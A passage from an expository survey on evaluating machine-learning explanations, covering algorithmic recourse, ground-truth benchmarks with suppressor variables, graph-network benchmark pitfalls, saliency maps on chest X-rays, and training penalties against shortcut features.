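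König and colleagues also give conditions that rule this out, such as linear equations with additive noise, under which advice to change only causes remains valid. They tested the methods in five synthetic settings and one based on college admissions data. In the college setting, retraining reduced the acceptance rate by nearly 80% for counterfactual explanations and causal recourse. Acceptance rates for improvement-focused advice did not fall in any setting. The experiments show how severe the problem can be but not how common it is, because König and colleagues made effects easier to change than causes. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) looks for solutions that remain stable under this feedback, but it assumes the structural causal model is known.

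### What a person contesting a decision is owed

These results support giving advice about causes to someone who wants to plan ahead. On an opposing view, if someone thinks a decision was wrong, the organisation owes them an explanation of the rule it applied, even if that rule doesn't reflect what causes the outcome.

An example from König and colleagues (2022) supports this view. A person is refused entry to an event because a model associates her country of origin with a high risk of Covid. Her country of origin doesn't cause infection, so improvement-focused advice would recommend vaccination without mentioning her country. She might follow the advice and never learn that she had grounds to object. König and colleagues accept that explanations for contesting a decision must reflect what the model based its prediction on. They suggest also telling her that a different country of origin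 would have lowered her predicted risk.

The same argument applies to other attempts to improve counterfactuals. Karimi and colleagues sensibly exclude race from the actions they recommend, but an applicant needs to know if her race affected the decision. An unjustified counterfactual is bad advice, but it may be evidence that the model is erratic. A rejected applicant has reason to complain if the bank would have approved her with a slightly lower salary, and she would not learn this from a search that removes such cases.

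Even on this view, the nearest counterfactual may not be enough. Knowing that the bank would have approved the loan with a balance of \$30,000 doesn't tell an applicant how salary affects the model's decision. Whoever chooses the distance function can also influence which feature appears in the explanation. A person contesting a decision therefore has a stronger claim to several counterfactuals, or to the rule itself. She may also need facts from outside the model, since she can't learn from the rule alone that her country of origin has no effect on infection.

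The organisation still has to decide whether to guarantee acceptance to everyone who reaches a counterfactual. If it does, it may commit itself to decisions it knows to be wrong, such as admitting infected visitors who have taken cough drops. Without a guarantee, people may spend money or years on changes that no longer get them accepted once the model is retrained. Improvement-focused advice reduces this conflict, but it usually requires more of the person who follows it. It also assumes that the target is worth improving. König and colleagues allow that gaming a model may be justified if the model serves a morally questionable purpose.

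## Tests on data whose generating process is known

In the recourse experiments, researchers wrote the equations that determined the outcomes, so they could count how many people improved. They can test feature attributions in the same way. With real patients, nobody knows for certain which features carry information about a disease, so an explanation that highlights an unexpected feature may be an error or a discovery. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) cites a survey in which one in three papers on explainable AI evaluated their methods only with anecdotal evidence.

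A ground-truth benchmark tests explanation methods on data built so that the informative features are known. The designer chooses these features, makes them depend on the target, and adds noise. The noise is often correlated across features, so that some uninformative features become suppressors. The designer then trains a model until it reaches a required accuracy. An explanation method scores the model's features, and a metric measures how well the high scores overlap with the chosen features.

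### A linear benchmark with a distractor

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* does this with images of only 8 × 8 pixels. Each image is a sum of three parts:

$$x = \lambda_1 a\, y + \lambda_2 d\, \rho + \lambda_3 \eta.$$

The class $y$ is 1 or −1, and the signal pattern $a$ has one blob in the upper left corner and one in the lower left. The distractor pattern $d$ has blobs in the upper left and upper right, and its strength $\rho$ varies randomly from image to image. Correlated noise $\eta$ affects every pixel. The upper right corner therefore contains the distractor without the signal, and a model can use it to remove the distractor from the upper left corner, as the second device did in the earlier example. Any importance an explanation assigns to the right half of the image is a false positive.

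The study generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each dataset. The classifiers were no better than chance without a signal and nearly perfect with the strongest signal.

It scored the explanations with two metrics. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen informative pixel gets a higher score than a randomly chosen uninformative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Missing informative pixels lowers the AUROC, and so does highlighting uninformative ones. The other metric is the share of informative pixels among those scoring above a threshold, which is set so that about 90% of the uninformative pixels fall below it. This metric is meant to penalise omissions less, because a model may not need every informative pixel.

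LIME and permutation importance levelled off at an AUROC of about 0.6, even when the classifiers were almost always right. Shapley values did moderately well. The study used a version that accounts for correlations between features, which fits the suppressor's small but nonzero conditional score in the earlier table. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a network's output back through its layers and divides it among the inputs, also did moderately well. However, LRP and permutation importance gave the upper right corner, which has no signal, much more importance than the lower left, which has no distractor. Pattern, FIRM and two extensions of Pattern to neural networks, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, scored nearly perfectly.

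In a harder version, the signal appeared only in the upper left corner, where the distractor covered it completely. Only 8 of the 64 pixels were informative, and a good classifier had to rely more on the upper right. The methods that had highlighted suppressors now did much worse on the second metric.

These results on 64 pixels confirm what the two-feature calculations showed. They are weaker evidence of which method explains a model best, because the benchmark counts a pixel as important if it is associated with the class, and Pattern measures almost exactly that association. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* acknowledges that in this linear setting the covariance between each pixel and the class is enough for the best possible score. A high score on this benchmark is therefore not evidence that an explanation describes the model.

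### Shapes on noisy backgrounds

Clark and colleagues extended the approach to problems that a linear model can't solve. Their 64 × 64-pixel images contain T-shaped and L-shaped Tetris blocks on a background of independent noise, smoothed noise or photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so background pixels near a shape become suppressors. There are 40,000 images for each combination of task and background.

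| Task | What distinguishes the classes | Weight of the signal | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | T near the upper left, or L near the lower right | 0.02–0.1 | 86–100% |
| Multiplicative | The same, but the shape scales the background instead of adding to it | 0.04–0.64 | 86–100% |
| Moving shapes | T or L, at any position and in any of four orientations | 0.375–0.6 | 89–100% |
| XOR | Both shapes, with the same sign or opposite signs | 0.1–0.2 | 99.9–100% |

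Clark and colleagues chose the signal's weight by trying 20 values and looking for one at which the models averaged at least 80% accuracy. They trained a small convolutional network and a multilayer perceptron (a plain neural network) on every task, and a logistic regression on the linear one. They then applied 16 explanation methods to test images that all the suitable models had classified correctly.

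The XOR task is an image version of the earlier product of two features, so no pixel is associated with the target on its own. The pixels that Clark and colleagues chose as informative therefore don't match the association criterion for this task, although they state that they do. They count these pixels as informative because of how they built the images, which is the sensible choice. Even a benchmark designed around suppressors had to depart from the SAP once it included an interaction.

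Clark and colleagues also needed metrics suited to images. One is the earth mover's distance, the average distance that importance would have to move to cover the informative pixels evenly. They divide it by the longest distance in the image, about 89 pixels, and subtract the result from 1. The metric gives credit for near misses, but high scores can be misleading. A map that misses the shapes by 9 pixels everywhere, more than the width of one of the squares that make up a shape, still scores 0.90.

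Importance mass accuracy is the share of all importance that falls on informative pixels. It doesn't penalise a map for missing some of those pixels, and what counts as a good score depends on the task. The two fixed shapes cover an eighth of the image, ignoring the slight smoothing of their edges, so a uniform grey map scores 0.125. The moving shapes are smaller, so the same map would score about 0.016.

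No method was best across the tasks. Smoothed backgrounds made explanations worse in most cases, as we would expect if the methods highlight suppressors. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear task and best on XOR, where both shapes have fixed positions, but not when the shapes moved. On moving shapes with smoothed backgrounds, the quality of explanations also differed considerably between the perceptron and the convolutional network, even though they were right 99.5% and 100% of the time.

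A Laplace filter, a standard tool for detecting edges, marks places where brightness changes abruptly and does not use the model. On smoothed backgrounds it beat nearly all sixteen explanation methods for both moving shapes and XOR, probably because the shapes have fairly sharp edges and the background has none. Clark and colleagues advise caution about the moving shapes, because the networks needed a strong signal to learn the task and this made the shapes unusually easy to see. The filter is still a useful baseline, since an explanation method that scores below it has not shown that access to the model helps.

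### PatternLocal's results

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal, their extension of Pattern to individual predictions, on three of these tasks, using networks with at least 90% accuracy. It clearly outperformed the other methods on XOR and on moving shapes with independent noise. On moving shapes with smoothed backgrounds, it beat the other explanation methods but did no better, and sometimes worse, than the edge filters.

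Another, more controlled experiment used XOR images of 8 × 8 pixels and kept the signal strength fixed while gradually replacing independent noise with correlated noise. PatternLocal's scores stayed about the same, while the other methods' scores got worse. This is good evidence that PatternLocal does what it was designed to do, because only the structure of the noise changed.

The comparisons between methods are weaker evidence. Gjølbye and colleagues ran 200 trials to find the settings that brought each adjustable method closest to the planted answers on validation images. PatternLocal had four settings to adjust, LIME had one, and the edge filters and several gradient methods had none, so some of PatternLocal's advantage may come from this tuning.

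Their other test used brain scans with artificial lesions. Oliveira and colleagues had created this dataset to study how pre-training a network on other images affects its explanations. They took scans of 1,007 healthy adults and inserted three to five lesions into each selected slice. The task is to tell regular lesions from irregular ones, based on the compactness

$$c = \frac{4\pi A}{p^2},$$

where $A$ is a lesion's area and $p$ its perimeter. A circle has a compactness of 1 and a square about 0.79. Regular lesions have at least 0.8 and irregular ones at most 0.4, and all the lesions in a slice are of the same kind.

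The table shows some of the results for a convolutional network. The distance here is the earth mover's distance itself, as a fraction of its maximum, so lower is better in every column. The right-hand columns include only the regions or pixels that a method scored above 0.9 on a scale up to 1.

| Method | Distance, all scores | Importance outside lesions, all scores | Distance, top scores | Importance outside lesions, top scores |
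|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 97% | **0.102** | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97% | 0.196 | 98% |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 96% | 0.185 | 100% |
| Sobel filter | 0.137 | 95% | 0.276 | 100% |
| Gradient | 0.124 | 93% | 0.171 | 80% |
| Integrated gradients | **0.101** | **89%** | 0.166 | **54%** |

When all scores were counted, PatternLocal was second worst of the nine methods in the full comparison, ahead of only LIME. It had the smallest distance when only the top scores were counted. Gjølbye and colleagues consider counting only the top scores more realistic, since people tend to look only at the most important regions. That is reasonable, but their conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperformed existing methods on both benchmarks holds for the lesions only with this threshold and this metric. On average, integrated gradients placed much more of its top importance inside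 the lesions than PatternLocal did, although its results varied so much between slices that it often missed the lesions entirely.

Resolution also affected the comparison. PatternLocal and LIME scored whole patches of the image, while the other methods scored single pixels. If a lesion fills 20% of a patch, even a method that selects the right patch places 80% of its importance outside the lesion.

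### When the model does not use the planted features

Faber and colleagues objected to this kind of test in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021) because the model may not use the features the designer planted. If it doesn't, a correct explanation of the model will score badly, and one that wrongly credits the planted features will score well.

Their paper is about graph neural networks, which take nodes and edges as input, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. An overview in *GraphFramEx* (2022) lists their tests as covering five explanation methods and networks with accuracies from 81% to 100%. *BAGEL* (2022), another benchmark for such networks, also raises the concern that it isn't always clear whether a model used the ground truth in its decision.

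*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes several ways that comparing explanations with planted answers can mislead. If the data allow more than one way to predict the right label, the network may have learned a different one from the one planted. Even if the planted way is the only one that works, a weak network may not have learned it. And if a random node or edge is enough to recover the planted answer, a good score is little evidence that the explanation method works. A similar problem arose with the edge filters on images.

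The linear task in *XAI-TRIS* shows how the first problem can arise even in a careful design. Each image contains either the T or the L, so a network that detects only the T can classify images well. A correct explanation of this network would highlight only the upper left, and importance mass accuracy would give that explanation a perfect score. But the designer has marked both places as informative. If the two places are 40 pixels apart, half of the importance has to be moved 40 pixels, and the normalised earth mover's score is about 0.78, lower than the 0.90 for the map that missed both shapes by 9 pixels. Clark and colleagues intended this metric to be lenient about omissions, but it is lenient only if the omitted pixels are close to highlighted ones.

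The strongest evidence for the objection comes from *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks* (Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda, 2024). It examines four synthetic datasets in which the class depends on small shapes attached to a random graph. In one, the shape is either a five-node "house" or a five-node ring. A house has six edges and a ring has five, so a network can tell the classes apart by the average degree, which is the average number of edges meeting at a node. It is exactly 2 for every graph with a ring and 2.08 for every graph with a house, which is what 25 and 26 edges among 25 nodes would give. In three of the four datasets, the average degree alone is enough to classify every graph correctly.

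Fontanesi and colleagues trained three kinds of graph network, all of which reached 100% accuracy on every dataset. They then scored each explanation against the planted shapes and against a second possible answer, the nodes with more than three connections, which raise the average degree. The table gives the AUROC for class activation mapping (CAM), which reads each node's contribution from the network's final layer. Each arrow goes from the score for the planted shapes to the score for the well-connected nodes.

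| Classes | Recursive network (GESN) | Convolutional network (GIN) | Convolutional network (GC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid or no grid | 0.81 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.82 | 1.00 → 0.73 |
| House or ring | 0.77 → 1.00 | 0.91 → 0.81 | 0.84 → 0.97 |
| Both grid and house, or only one | 0.70 → 1.00 | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.95 → 0.90 |

CAM's explanations of the recursive network match the planted answers rather badly but match the alternative answer, the well-connected nodes, perfectly. Integrated gradients gave almost the same result for this network, with scores of at least 0.99 for the well-connected nodes, so the network probably learned to use node degree.

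It is less clear what the convolutional networks learned. For GIN on the grid dataset, CAM fits the planted shapes better than the well-connected nodes, but integrated gradients fits the well-connected nodes perfectly and the planted shapes at 0.86. Fontanesi and colleagues suggest that gradients favour well-connected nodes when the nodes have no informative features of their own. If so, we can't use integrated gradients to determine which rule the network follows. It is also somewhat circular to use explanations to find out what a network learned when the benchmark is meant to test whether those explanations are right.

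### Forcing the model to use the right features

One reply is to design the data so that a model can reach the required accuracy in only one way. The fourth graph dataset comes closest to doing so. Its classes depend on whether the graph contains a green or a blue house, and average degree ranges from 2.03 to 2.35 in both classes, which removes it as a shortcut. On this dataset, CAM scored at least 0.99 for all three networks and integrated gradients at least 0.94, while GNNExplainer scored 0.52 for GIN, which is close to chance. That result is better evidence against GNNExplainer than a low score on the other datasets would be, although the designer can rule out only the shortcuts she has thought of.

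The accuracy a benchmark requires also affects which features a model must use to pass. In the earlier example with two devices, a model that ignored the suppressor was right in about 87% of cases, and the optimal model in about 97%. If the benchmark requires 95%, every model that passes must use both features. If it requires 80%, as *XAI-TRIS* does, a model that uses only the informative feature also passes. For the graphs with a house or a ring, no accuracy requirement could separate the two rules, because both are perfectly accurate.

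But this reply creates a problem for tests with suppressors, because an accuracy of 95% proves that the model uses the suppressor as well as the informative feature. If an explanation correctly reports that the model uses the suppressor, the benchmark counts a false positive. The benchmark is built so that fidelity to the model and association with the target require different answers, and it scores explanations only on association.

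Clark and colleagues would accept this, because they want to measure association with the target. A low score then means that an explanation would mislead someone who reads it as a list of features related to the target, though it may still describe the model accurately.

### Checking what the model relies on

Another reply is to test directly whether the model relies on the planted features, by changing them and recording its output. *GInX-Eval* (2023) compares the planted answer with explanation methods as if it were one of them, along with a random answer and an inverted one that gives each edge 1 minus its true importance. This is sensible because, if the planted answer did no better than its inverse on a test of what the network depends on, there would be little reason to grade other explanations against it.

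*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) compared explanations with known answers on three graph datasets. It also scored the explanations for necessity (whether the prediction changes without the highlighted part) and sufficiency (whether that part alone preserves the prediction). Agreement with the known answers correlated strongly with these scores, which is some evidence that the networks didn't mostly ignore the planted features. But a correlation across explanations doesn't show that any particular network used those features, and deleting parts of a graph can create inputs unlike the training data.

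A benchmark designer can sometimes avoid unrealistic inputs because she knows how to generate realistic ones. In the XOR task, reversing the sign of the T while keeping the L and the background produces an ordinary image from the other class. A network that ignored either shape would be right only half the time, so the reported accuracies of 99.9% and above already show that the networks use both. XOR is therefore the task in *XAI-TRIS* that best answers Faber and colleagues' objection, although its informative pixels all fail the SAP.

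The graphs with a house or a ring don't allow such a test. The shape and the number of edges always change together, so an input that separates them, such as a ring with an extra edge elsewhere, is unlike anything in the training data. The network's output for such a graph would still suggest which rule it uses, but it would be an extrapolation and might not reflect how the network handles ordinary graphs.

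### Counting only false positives

The remaining reply is to stop penalising explanations for omitting planted features. Importance mass accuracy does this, and the threshold metric in the linear benchmark is meant to. A metric that works this way does not give a lower score to a correct explanation of a network that detects only the T, or of a network that classifies a brain scan from a single lesion because all the lesions in the slice are of the same kind.

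This works only if the model uses only the planted features. A network that uses average degree depends on well-connected nodes outside the planted shape, so a correct explanation highlights those nodes, and they are counted as false positives. The leniency can also reward bad explanations. A map that puts all importance on one pixel of the T gets a perfect importance mass accuracy, even if the network uses only the L.

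*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* found that eight leading methods did badly on graphs where the ground-truth explanation contained many nodes and edges. The methods may be poor at finding large structures, or the network may have used only part of the structure, which it has more opportunity to do when the structure is large. A score that penalises explanations for leaving out parts of the structure can't distinguish between these possibilities.

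### From synthetic data to real data

The exact scores from these tests are unlikely to hold on other data. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* does not claim that its results hold universally, because the influence of suppressors may differ considerably between applications. Even the rankings changed from one synthetic dataset to another. PatternNet was among the best methods on linear data but not on moving shapes. The Laplace filter beat nearly every method on moving shapes with smoothed backgrounds, but its strongest responses on the brain scans fell almost entirely outside the lesions. When rankings change this much between datasets built for similar purposes, a method's rank on one of them is weak evidence of how well it will work on a hospital's data.

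Failures on these tests generalize to real data better than successes do, because one counterexample is enough to refute a general guarantee. LIME highlighted uninformative pixels in a linear problem with nearly perfect classifiers, so a doctor can't assume that a feature is related to a disease just because LIME highlights it, even if she doesn't know how common suppressors are in her data. But a method that passes may have benefited from sharp edges or fixed positions in the test data, or from settings tuned to the answers.

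*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* recommends that analysts routinely run simulations with realistic ground truth from their own domain. A hospital could, for example, insert artificial lesions into its own scans, train the kind of network it plans to use and check whether the explanations highlight them. This would test the method against real anatomy and the hospital's own imaging noise. However, the network in the simulation would not be the one used on patients, and Clark and colleagues found that explanation quality can differ widely even between networks with almost the same accuracy. If the method failed the test, the hospital would have a good reason not to rely on it for finding lesions, but passing would not establish which image features the deployed network uses.

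## Checking explanations against what experts know

A hospital knows where the lesions are in a scan if it inserted them artificially, but on real scans it depends on radiologists' knowledge. Researchers use such knowledge to compare explanations with what an expert would have highlighted, to train models not to rely on features that experts rule out, and to add facts the model never learned to its explanations. These uses can interfere with one another. For example, if developers trained a model to satisfy radiologists, a radiologist's approval of its explanations is weaker evidence that the model works.

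### Saliency maps and radiologists' outlines

A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, displayed as a heat map. Showing one beside each prediction is supposed to let a doctor notice when a model relies on the wrong part of an X-ray. In 2022, Saporta and colleagues compared seven widely used saliency methods with radiologists on ten conditions commonly diagnosed from chest X-rays, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. One group of radiologists outlined the findings on X-rays from Stanford Hospital, and a second group marked the same findings to provide a human benchmark. The maps located the findings less accurately than the second group did.

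Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, reused these outlines. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States, then tested both models on X-rays from the Clinical Center, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Their main saliency method was Grad-CAM, which takes the feature maps from a late layer of the network, weights each by how strongly the score for a finding responds to it, adds them up and keeps the positive part. The table shows how often the map's highest point fell inside the area radiologists had marked.

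| X-rays | Findings | Convolutional network | Transformer | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, with human benchmark | 520 | 57.5% | 38.1% | 88.8% |
| Stanford, all outlined findings | 827 | 54.1% | 36.8% | |
| NIH | 191 | 48.7% | 18.8% | |
| Hanoi | 1,243 | 32.7% | 22.4% | |

The hit rates behind these averages vary widely. The convolutional network's maps hit 96% of the enlarged hearts at the NIH but only 5% of the cases of pleural thickening, a thickening of the lung's lining, in Hanoi. An enlarged heart is a big target in the middle of the chest, so even a vague map can hit it. A miss doesn't always mean the map is wrong, because a correct explanation need not highlight a finding that the network failed to detect. Among findings that the convolutional network did flag at Stanford, the hit rate was 69%.

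A doctor at a new hospital has a harder question, which is whether a flagged finding is real. Between 47% and 66% of the networks' flags were false alarms, depending on the network and the hospital. She can't compare the map with an outline, because if the finding doesn't exist there is nothing to outline. Chapagai and colleagues therefore tested a weaker expectation, that the evidence for a chest disease should lie in the chest:

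$$E = \frac{\text{share of the map's total inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest fills}}.$$

If the chest fills 60% of the image and contains 90% of the map's total, $E$ is 1.5. If the map is spread evenly over the image, $E$ is 1. For the convolutional network, the median $E$ was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every hospital, for both correct and false flags.

The next table gives the probability that a correct flag scores higher than a false one, so 0.5 is chance. Confidence here means how far the network's output was above its threshold for flagging a finding.

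| Score (convolutional network) | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration in the chest, $E$ | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

Adding $E$ to a detector that already used confidence never helped noticeably. Chapagai and colleagues could rule out a gain of more than 0.011 for either network at any hospital, and in Hanoi adding $E$ made the convolutional network's detector worse. At the NIH, where they had calibrated the detector, predictions whose maps were concentrated in the chest were slightly more often wrong once confidence was taken into account, so the detector learned to treat such maps as a sign of error. In Hanoi these predictions were more often right, probably in large part because the network flagged a different mix of findings there. Within single findings, $E$ was close to chance at both hospitals.

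This is strong evidence against one use of saliency maps. It covers two kinds of network and three sites, and LIME and SHAP scores for the convolutional network also went from roughly chance at the NIH to above chance in Hanoi. The maps changed almost completely when Chapagai and colleagues gave the final layer random weights, so they did depend on what the networks had learned. But the expectation tested is easy to meet even when the network is wrong, because a false alarm about pneumonia usually rests on something in the lungs that resembles pneumonia, and its map then lies in the chest too. Chapagai and colleagues also did not test whether a radiologist examining the maps would notice more than $E$ captures.

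*Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps* (2021) uses a different standard, radiologists' eye movements. A network with built-in attention gates produced the maps most similar to where radiologists looked. However, radiologists also look at places to rule out disease, so their gaze doesn't show where they found the evidence, and it shows even less about where the network found it.

### What a mismatch can mean

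Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness to the model from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Researchers often conflate the two. Comparing an explanation with radiologists' outlines measures its plausibility.

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a text classifier's predictions by highlighting parts of the text. It highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when the classifier is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, so they make better decisions, even though every explanation is a false account of the classifier. Better decisions therefore don't prove that an explanation is faithful, although they may be all that a user cares about.

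People can know one fact about a model without understanding the rest of it, and they can use that fact to check an explanation. A developer who pastes a hospital's name onto X-rays and sees the predictions change knows that the model responds to the name, so she can reject an explanation that denies it. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in tests of faithfulness, because people who could judge whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They are right about judgements of how an explanation looks, but the developer's test doesn't require her to understand the whole model.

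Researchers apply the same standard to models that supposedly need no separate explanation. For example, the evaluation of *MedicalPatchNet*, a chest X-ray network designed to explain itself patch by patch, also uses the Stanford outlines. A good score would show that the network's maps are plausible, but not that they are faithful, because faithfulness depends on how the network combines the patches.

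Suppose a radiologist sees disease in the lower left of an X-ray, but the saliency map highlights the upper right. The explanation may be wrong. For instance, the convolutional network in Chapagai and colleagues' study computes its last feature map on only a 10 × 10 grid, so each cell of a Grad-CAM map covers 32 × 32 pixels and can blur a small lesion into its surroundings. Alternatively, the explanation may be correct and the model flawed, because it relies on a label that a technician placed in the corner.

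Finally, the radiologist's expectation may be mistaken. The upper right may show a sign of the disease that she doesn't know about. Or she may be right that this region is unrelated to the disease but wrong to infer that a good model would ignore it, because the region may be a suppressor variable, like age in the blood pressure example.

Experiments can narrow these possibilities. If replacing the upper right of the X-ray with the same region from other realistic X-rays never changes the output, the explanation is probably wrong. If the output changes, the developer can test the model at hospitals where the region should have no connection with the disease. A sharp drop in accuracy there suggests that the model uses a shortcut. If accuracy stays about the same, the radiologist has a reason to reconsider, although the same shortcut may exist at the other hospitals.

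A match is also ambiguous, because a saliency map can look plausible for reasons unrelated to the model. The edge filter in the synthetic tests often highlighted the right shapes without using the model. If a network relies on a hospital label while its saliency map highlights edges in the lungs, the radiologist will see nothing wrong.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

In their best-known successes, explanations exposed a shortcut, a feature that predicts the target in the training data but has no meaningful connection to it. Explanations helped Lapuschkin and colleagues identify one such shortcut, the watermark that revealed the answer. In 2021, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reported that networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied on shortcuts such as text markers on the images, and did worse at other hospitals.

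These cases show that explanations can help, but not how often, because shortcuts that nobody noticed don't become published examples. To measure how often explanations help, researchers need models with shortcuts that they know about but the users don't.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built such models. For one task, estimating bone age from hand X-rays, they pasted a hospital tag, "MGH", onto the training images of children before puberty, so that a model could identify the class from the tag. In other versions, the signal was a stripe pattern or a blurred background. They also used knee X-rays and dog photographs.

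They then checked that each model used its planted signal. They added the signal to images that the model hadn't assigned to the marked class and measured what percentage it then assigned to that class. They called a model spurious if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every signal and class.

With both kinds of model available, they could ask three questions about an explanation method.

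| Question | Comparison | Result for feature attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Does it reveal a signal that the user suspects? | Spurious model's explanation of a marked image, against the true location of the signal | Yes for the tag and stripes, less so for blur |
| Would it alert a user who has only unmarked images? | Explanations of unmarked images by the spurious and normal models | Not reliably |
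| Does it raise false alarms? | Explanations of marked images by the spurious and normal models | Yes, it can highlight a signal that the model ignores |

The second result is partly unavoidable, because an explanation can't correctly highlight a tag that isn't in the image. The result still matters to an engineer who receives a finished model and tests it on images from a hospital that doesn't use the tag. The third result is more damaging, because the engineer may reject a sound model. A tag has sharp edges, which may be why attributions highlight it even when the model doesn't use it.

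Blur is difficult for a different reason. A heat map can show that the background matters, but not whether the model responds to what is in the background or to how sharp it is. Adebayo and colleagues mention a hip-fracture model that relied on the type of scanner, and the same difficulty would arise there. Differences between scanners could affect every pixel slightly, so there may be no suspicious region for a heat map to highlight.

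Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The participants saw predictions of dog breeds and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment. Some also saw explanations, which were either attributions, rankings of the most influential training images, or scores for how much the model depended on a named concept such as stripes. A random half of the participants were warned about possible spurious signals. The concept scores helped people detect that a model relied on a spurious signal, but only when they had been warned and the signal was visible. The other types of explanation didn't help, even with the warning.

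A radiologist might do better than these participants, because she knows more about X-rays than they knew about dog breeds, but she would still have to think of the shortcut. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more favourable. According to its subtitle, some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations, and it proposes a score that can be compared across types of explanation. But even if a statistical comparison can separate the explanations of a spurious model from those of a normal one, an engineer usually has only one model and doesn't know which kind it is.

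Explanations may be better at suggesting what to test than at showing that nothing is wrong, which would explain both the successes and the failures. Someone who notices a highlighted watermark can add it to other images and see whether the predictions change, a test that doesn't depend on the explanation being right. But people learn little from seeing nothing suspicious in an explanation, especially about shortcuts that don't occupy a recognisable place in the image.

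### Penalising reliance on features that experts rule out

Once an expert knows about a shortcut, developers can train the model to avoid it. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed one way in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017). The expert marks the features that shouldn't matter, and the training loss gets an extra term. In a simplified form, the loss is

$$\sum_n L\bigl(y_n, f(x_n)\bigr) + \lambda \sum_n \sum_j \left(A_{nj}\, \frac{\partial f(x_n)}{\partial x_{nj}}\right)^2,$$

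where $A_{nj}$ is 1 if the expert rules out feature $j$ in example $n$ and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards accuracy. The second penalises any change in the output when a ruled-out feature changes slightly, and $\lambda$ sets how much this matters.

An example shows how the penalty affects accuracy. The target is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature measures the state of the lungs and equals the target plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The second measures a tag on the X-ray. At the training hospital, it equals the target plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, so it is the better predictor. At a new hospital, it has the same distribution but is unrelated to the target. A linear model fitted with squared error performs as follows.

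| $\lambda$ (per example) | Weight on the tag relative to the lungs | Accuracy at the training hospital | Accuracy at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 99% | 54% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 95% | 76% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 86% | 84% |
| No limit | 0 | 84% | 84% |

A developer who judged these models only by accuracy at the training hospital would choose no penalty. Ross and colleagues found a similar benefit on digit images whose corner squares revealed the label during training but not testing. The penalised network kept most of the accuracy that an ordinary one lost.

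The method works only if the expert marks every form of the shortcut. If a second tag in the example always agreed with the first and the expert marked only one, the model would shift all its weight to the other. The penalty would be zero, and accuracy at the new hospital would again be 54%. The gradient also describes only small changes to the training examples, so a network can keep the penalty low and still respond to a large change in a ruled-out feature.

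A mistaken constraint can do harm at every hospital. In the earlier example with two devices, the second records only noise, so an expert could truthfully say that it is unrelated to the disease. But if the developers penalised reliance on it, accuracy would fall from 97% to 87% wherever the devices share noise. The expert should therefore rule out a feature because its connection with the target will not hold where the hospital uses the model, not because it is unrelated to the target.

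*Knowledge-based XAI through CBR* (Weber, Shrestha and Johs, 2021) describes two methods that let experts supply other kinds of knowledge. One penalises explanations that depart from human labels or from known interactions between features. In the other, an expert corrects the model's explanations as it learns. The finished model's explanations will tend to agree with the experts because all of these methods reward agreement during training. The model's accuracy under changed conditions is a better test of whether the constraint worked.

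### Adding knowledge that the model lacks

Weber and colleagues reason that a model may need less information to make a decision than people need to understand that decision, so they add outside knowledge after training. Their method uses case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by finding similar past ones.

In one study, a neural network accepted or rejected 54 synthetic loan applications based on job stability, credit score and debt. Weber and colleagues wrote 15 explanation categories using their own knowledge and online resources. One is that an applicant with neither a job nor an excellent credit score should be rejected. A separate classifier chose a category for each application by comparing it with similar ones. It chose the assigned category 54% of the time when it had only the network's inputs and output, and 66% when it also had five features based on domain knowledge.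 In a study of images with 12 categories, additional features raised the accuracy from 24% to 37%.

Weber and colleagues call these gains modest. Even perfect accuracy would show only that the second classifier reproduces the categories people assigned. The classifier has no access to the network's internals, so two networks that reached the same decisions in different ways would receive the same explanations. The loan categories are better described as justifications, meaning reasons that would support the decision.

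Testing a model can show that some justifications also describe its behaviour. The loan network has three inputs with four possible values each, so there are only 64 possible applications. An auditor could run them all and see whether the network rejects everyone who has neither a job nor an excellent credit score. If it does, the rule correctly describes the network's behaviour, whoever wrote it. If the network had hundreds of inputs, she could test only a sample of the possible applications.

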